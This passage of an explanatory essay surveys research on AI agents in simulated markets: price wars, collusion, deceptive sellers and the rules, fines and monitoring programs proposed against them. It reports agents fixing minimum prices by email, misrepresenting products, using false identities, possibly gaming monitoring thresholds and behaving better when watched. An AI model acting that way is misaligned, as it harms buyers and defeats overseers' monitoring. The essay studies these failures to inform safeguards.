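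One proposal from Tomašev and colleagues is a separate currency for agents, which owners could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. This would limit the spread of damage from a crash or a ruinous price war, but it wouldn't stop agents from lying or fixing prices inside the market. Another is an auction in which every user's agent gets the same budget to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. If it works, nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own, a standard of fairness from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The auction is meant to reduce unequal bargaining power, not to prevent deception, ruin or price fixing, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a more capable agent may still bid better with the same budget.

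Tomašev and colleagues also describe "mission economies", in which a market pays agents for progress towards an agreed public goal, such as cutting plastic pollution. Such a market could put a price on externalities that ordinary buyers ignore. But it would need a measure of progress, and agents could pursue the measure instead of the goal, a danger the paper also raises. All three ideas are untested proposals.

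### Two stubborn negotiators

Hadfield and Koh show more precisely how owners' choices can defeat them. In what they call a preference selection game, each owner first chooses its agent's preferences, and then the agents bargain. People have long sent negotiators who are less desperate for a deal than they are. There are limits to how far this can go with human negotiators, but an owner can give an AI agent almost any preferences.

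Suppose a sale would create $100 of gains for a buyer and a seller to divide. Two flexible agents split the $100 evenly. A stubborn agent refuses anything below $70, and a flexible agent facing it accepts the remaining $30.

| | The other agent is flexible | The other agent is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **A flexible agent earns** | $50 | $30 |
| **A stubborn agent earns** | $70 | $0 |

Either owner gains $20 by being the only one to choose a stubborn agent. If both do it, their demands add up to $140 and the deal fails. An owner who could see the other's choice would back down, since $30 is better than nothing. If neither can see, the two types earn the same when a share p of owners choose stubborn agents, where

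70 × (1 − p) = 30p + 50 × (1 − p), so p = 0.4

At that point 16% of deals fail, and each owner earns $42 on average instead of $50.

A platform could prevent this by splitting the gains evenly whenever two agents' demands conflict. Both owners would then choose stubborn agents, every deal would go through, and each side would get $50. The rule works without making either agent kinder, but the platform has to know that the sale is worth $100, which both sides have reasons to misstate.

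A developer could instead train its agents never to demand more than half. That works well if rival developers do the same, but an owner whose agent meets a stubborn one would still get only $30.

### Firms that won't follow a price down

In the Crash, the simulated market where most firms run by Gemini and GPT went bankrupt, Karten and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling some of the five firms to act as a "price anchor". These firms were never to sell below cost, including overheads, and were to ignore rivals' price cuts and buy only the stock they expected to sell. Each also reviewed its own most successful days before setting prices.

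The instructions worked well when buyers didn't compare prices. When each buyer saw only one firm, giving the instructions to three of the five firms kept bankruptcies between 13% and 20%, depending on the model. When each buyer saw three firms, more than 80% of firms failed under Gemini and GPT, even though three of the five had the instructions. Under GPT, fewer firms failed (67%) when none had the instructions, though the difference amounts to only a few firms. Under Gemini, failures fell to 7% when all five firms had the instructions. When buyers saw every firm, giving all five the instructions didn't prevent widespread bankruptcy.

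Karten and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market stable. All five firms were anchors at first, and they reduced the number of anchors as results improved. During training, survival rose from 21% to 87% and prices settled near $2.00. A score combining bankruptcies and price swings, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.39 to between 0.62 and 0.64.

Each training market lasted only 32 days, compared with a year for the main experiments. Even a firm that sells at cost takes longer than that to run out of money, so the training couldn't reveal slow failures. The trained model also came first of 20 on an "Economic Alignment Score", with 0.79 against 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because Karten and colleagues devised the score and used it to grade the training.

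### A stable price can be a fixed price

In the stable markets, prices ranged from $1.45 to $2.69, against a unit cost of $1. Five equal firms would need to charge $1.33 to cover their overheads as well. Buyers pay 9% more than that at $1.45, which seems fair for keeping five sellers in business, but about twice as much at $2.69.

The alignment score can't distinguish these cases, because it has no term for what buyers pay. Its "welfare" component is the market's survival rate, and another component rewards profit. A cartel with high, steady prices and no bankruptcies would score very well on both.

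The instruction to ignore price cuts also resembles the minimum prices that vending-machine agents agreed on by email. If five competing owners agreed to give their agents this instruction, a court could reasonably treat that as an agreement to fix prices. An owner who chose the instruction alone would usually be acting lawfully, although buyers might pay the same prices in either case.

A platform could forbid sellers from pricing below their own costs while leaving them free to cut prices above that level. This would prevent selling at a loss, whether deliberate or mistaken. Some firms would still fail, because a firm with many customers can survive at a price that ruins a smaller rival. A rule that prevented all such failures would have to stop larger firms from charging prices they can afford, which would keep some prices higher than competition would.

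### Fines for dividing a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested rules against collusion. Two firms chose how much of each of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing the products between them.

The experiment copied an earlier one in which each product cost one firm $40 a unit and the other $50, and the price in dollars was 100 minus half the total output. Under ordinary competition, the firm with the lower cost would make about 47 units of a product and the other about 27, at a price of about $63. If each firm instead made only the product that cost it less, it would produce 60 units, charge $70, and increase its profit from about $1,444 to $1,800 a round.

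Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules, running each 90 times with three models and every pairing of them. The first had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban to the firms' prompts. In the third, a simple program monitored output and market shares for signs of coordination. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm that persisted. Firms could also earn back good standing.

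| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% | $79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | $76,711 |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion under all six combinations of models. The program did enforce them, imposing 427 fines and taking some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

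The reasoning behind the fines is that collusion stops paying when

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance of punishment and S is what the punishment costs the firm. In the example, colluding earns an extra $356 a round. A fine of 35% on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which deters a firm only if it expects to pay at least 56% of the time. At 75%, a 26% chance is enough. Nothing in this calculation requires the agent to care about the law.

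The program punished firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the researchers measured collusion by those same two quantities, a weakness that Goodhart's law would predict. Two firms that each cut output of both products equally would raise prices without affecting that measure. Profits fell by 16%, but this figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested only two firms at a time, and they acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

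### What carries over from cartel law

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers how the methods governments have long used against human cartels might apply to AI agents. These methods all address price fixing, and some suit agents much better than others.

Leniency for cartel members who report the cartel probably transfers worst to AI agents. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, one member, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. A platform could similarly reward the first agent to report a cartel. But an agent that learned by trial and error not to change its price may not recognise that it belongs to a cartel, so it couldn't report one. Agents that negotiated by email could report each other, but they could also make false reports or form cartels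 to take turns collecting the reward.

Idowu and colleagues describe a version in which no seller has to confess. The platform promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. In theory, every seller then rushes to cut first and the platform never has to pay. But the platform would have to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, and rivals cut their prices in both cases.

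Auditing AI agents should be easier than auditing people, because a platform can record every message and price. But the records are hard to interpret, because sellers running on the same model may open at the same price just because they are alike. An auditor therefore needs to know how they would behave if they were competing honestly. An owner can also evade sanctions on an agent by changing it slightly and relaunching it as a new one.

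Changing the market looks more promising, since it doesn't require anyone to prove intent. One option is to make sellers wait to see each other's prices, so that rivals take longer to punish a price cut. But buyers need current prices to compare offers, and a seller's agent could pose as a buyer to see them.

Another option is to make market entry easier. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, arrived in 2012 and forced them to launch low-cost brands.

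Some of these changes would make deception easier. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents temporary names so that they can't form lasting partnerships, but buyers then couldn't recognise a seller that had cheated them. A market with both false listings and high prices would do better to keep names permanent and encourage new sellers to enter.

### Careful buyers and traceable sellers

Karten and colleagues tried to counter deception by making buyers more sceptical. They told buyers in their used-car market what cars of each quality usually cost, warned them that some sellers lied, and asked them to weigh each description against the seller's rating and their own past purchases. When half of the 12 seller identities belonged to one deceiver, these instructions cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even and bid about as often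 as before.

Training added less. A trained buyer detected 92% of the false sellers, up from 88% before training, even though the number of false identities more than doubled during training. It still bought from false sellers 11% of the time. Its rate of buying from honest sellers stayed between 17% and 33%, which suggests that some of its safety came from buying little.

Better identification would help even careless buyers. Tomašev and colleagues propose signed digital credentials, such as a marketplace's confirmation that a seller completed its past sales. An honest seller could take this record to another platform instead of starting again as a distrusted newcomer. But a dishonest seller would show only its good credentials, so buyers would need to see its full history.

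They also discuss proof that a real and unique person is behind an account, for instance through an iris scan. They intend this mainly to stop one person from claiming a benefit many times, but it would also make it much harder for a cheat to return under a new name. It could help against price fixing too, since one firm could no longer pose as several competitors.

Identifying agents also gives courts someone to hold responsible. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring every agent that signs contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for its actions. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee little of what it will do.

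Their alternative is to treat an agent as a legal person, like a company, with its own assets that a court could seize. How well this works depends on how much the agent owns. In the earlier example, a firm makes $40 a month if it checks its agent's work and $80 if it doesn't, because other people bear $70 of the damage. If the agent alone were liable for that $70 and its owner had given it only $30, skipping the checks would still earn the owner $50. The owner has a reason to check only if the agent has more than $40 to lose. Without a minimum level of assets or insurance, legal personhood could protect owners more than their victims.

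Liability mainly addresses deception and harm to outsiders. It is harder to apply to tacit collusion, because each owner can truthfully say that its agent never agreed to anything. The agents' supplier may be a better target, since Hadfield and Koh warn that a company could sell agents precisely because they are good at keeping prices high.

### Testing a model among competitors

Developers could catch some of these problems before an agent starts selling, but ordinary tests examine one model at a time. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such tests can miss. In its simulation, ten simulated users chose which of several models should answer their factual questions, and each user came to favour models that had answered correctly.

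Qwen3 scored highest on the same questions in a conventional test. It received 58% of the questions in the second half of the simulation when it was available from the start, but only 36% when it was introduced at the halfway point. It was equally accurate both times, but when it was introduced late, its rivals already had loyal users. The simulation was small, and the models didn't set prices or advertise. Still, a developer could test sellers in much the same way, by putting a new model among rivals and letting them adapt to each other.

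Such a test could cover deception, ruin and price fixing if it measured each of them. Passing agents on market share alone would be dangerous, because the agent that sold a contact database as a product scraper would have scored higher than the agents that described the database truthfully.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which they wrote for the Australian government in August, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) of the Gradient Institute point out that a single company can't run this test properly because it can't inspect its rivals' agents. They recommend that companies sharing a marketplace test their agents together. They also suggest varying whether the prompt says that anyone is watching, which would help detect models that behave better when they suspect a test. Hadfield and Koh go further and suggest licences for agents in fields such as law and finance, with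 minimum standards for training and testing.

Reid and colleagues match other safeguards to particular failures. They propose countering deceptive bargaining with human approval for large purchases and a period in which either side can cancel. To counter collusion, they want the marketplace to monitor prices across all sellers. They would also require companies to monitor their own agents, since a company profits when its agent colludes. They suggest delays and automatic pauses to limit sudden swings, such as thousands of shopping agents switching insurer at once. These would also slow a price war, but selling below cost would still be just as ruinous.

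One proposal is to keep the triggers for automatic limits on shared resources secret, so that agents can't stay just below them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made their rulebook public, because agents can't respond to a penalty they don't know about. A marketplace could address both concerns by publishing the penalties but keeping the exact thresholds secret, though honest sellers might then find it hard to know whether they risk a penalty.

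### When only some sellers hold back

The hardest objection to this is that an agent with scruples may lose to one without them. Reid and colleagues accept this for shared resources, arguing that a company whose agents conserve a resource is "quickly out-extracted by counterparties that do not", so restraint has to be compulsory.

The Crash shows how this can happen. Suppose three of the five firms hold their price at $2.00, the other two charge less, and each buyer compares three firms. Only one buyer in ten sees just the three restrained firms, so those firms share three of the day's 30 sales. Each makes $1 a day before paying $2 in overheads. With the market's 5% daily charge on cash, a firm with $500 runs out of money in about 64 days. This helps explain why three anchors out of five weren't enough.

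Restraint doesn't always put a firm out of business, however. While Karten and colleagues were training their model, between 84% and 99% of the restrained firms survived. The survival rate of their unrestrained rivals rose from 0% to 68%, apparently because a few steady prices stopped the slide for everyone. But the rivals got this protection without holding back themselves, and survival rates don't show which approach earned more, which an owner choosing between them would want to know.

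Honesty can also make agents less successful. The agents that described the contact database truthfully sold nothing, and the simulated prosecutors became less persuasive when their training penalised dishonest tactics. An owner who looked only at results would drop both kinds of agent.

If a rule binds every seller, nobody loses by complying. Such a rule can even make sellers richer, as in the market where sellers could stake money on their claims of quality and buyers bought more. If a platform introduced one, its honest sellers might support it.

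Sellers would have less reason to welcome rules against collusion, because such rules cut their profits by 16% in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. They might move to a platform without such rules. But buyers gain from lower prices, and sellers can't easily leave a market that buyers prefer, just as carmakers couldn't leave California. A platform that earns money by attracting buyers therefore has a reason to enforce the rules, though one that takes a percentage of each sale may be tempted to tolerate high prices.

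That reasoning fails when the harm falls on outsiders. If agents get cheap data by overloading small shops' websites, the data's buyers and sellers are both better off on a platform that permits this, much as New York's drivers and garages both gained when a polluting car passed its test. No platform would attract customers by banning the practice, so a law would have to ban it on every platform. Reid and colleagues note that no central authority can set rules for every agent on the open internet, so there the law would have to apply to the agents' owners instead.
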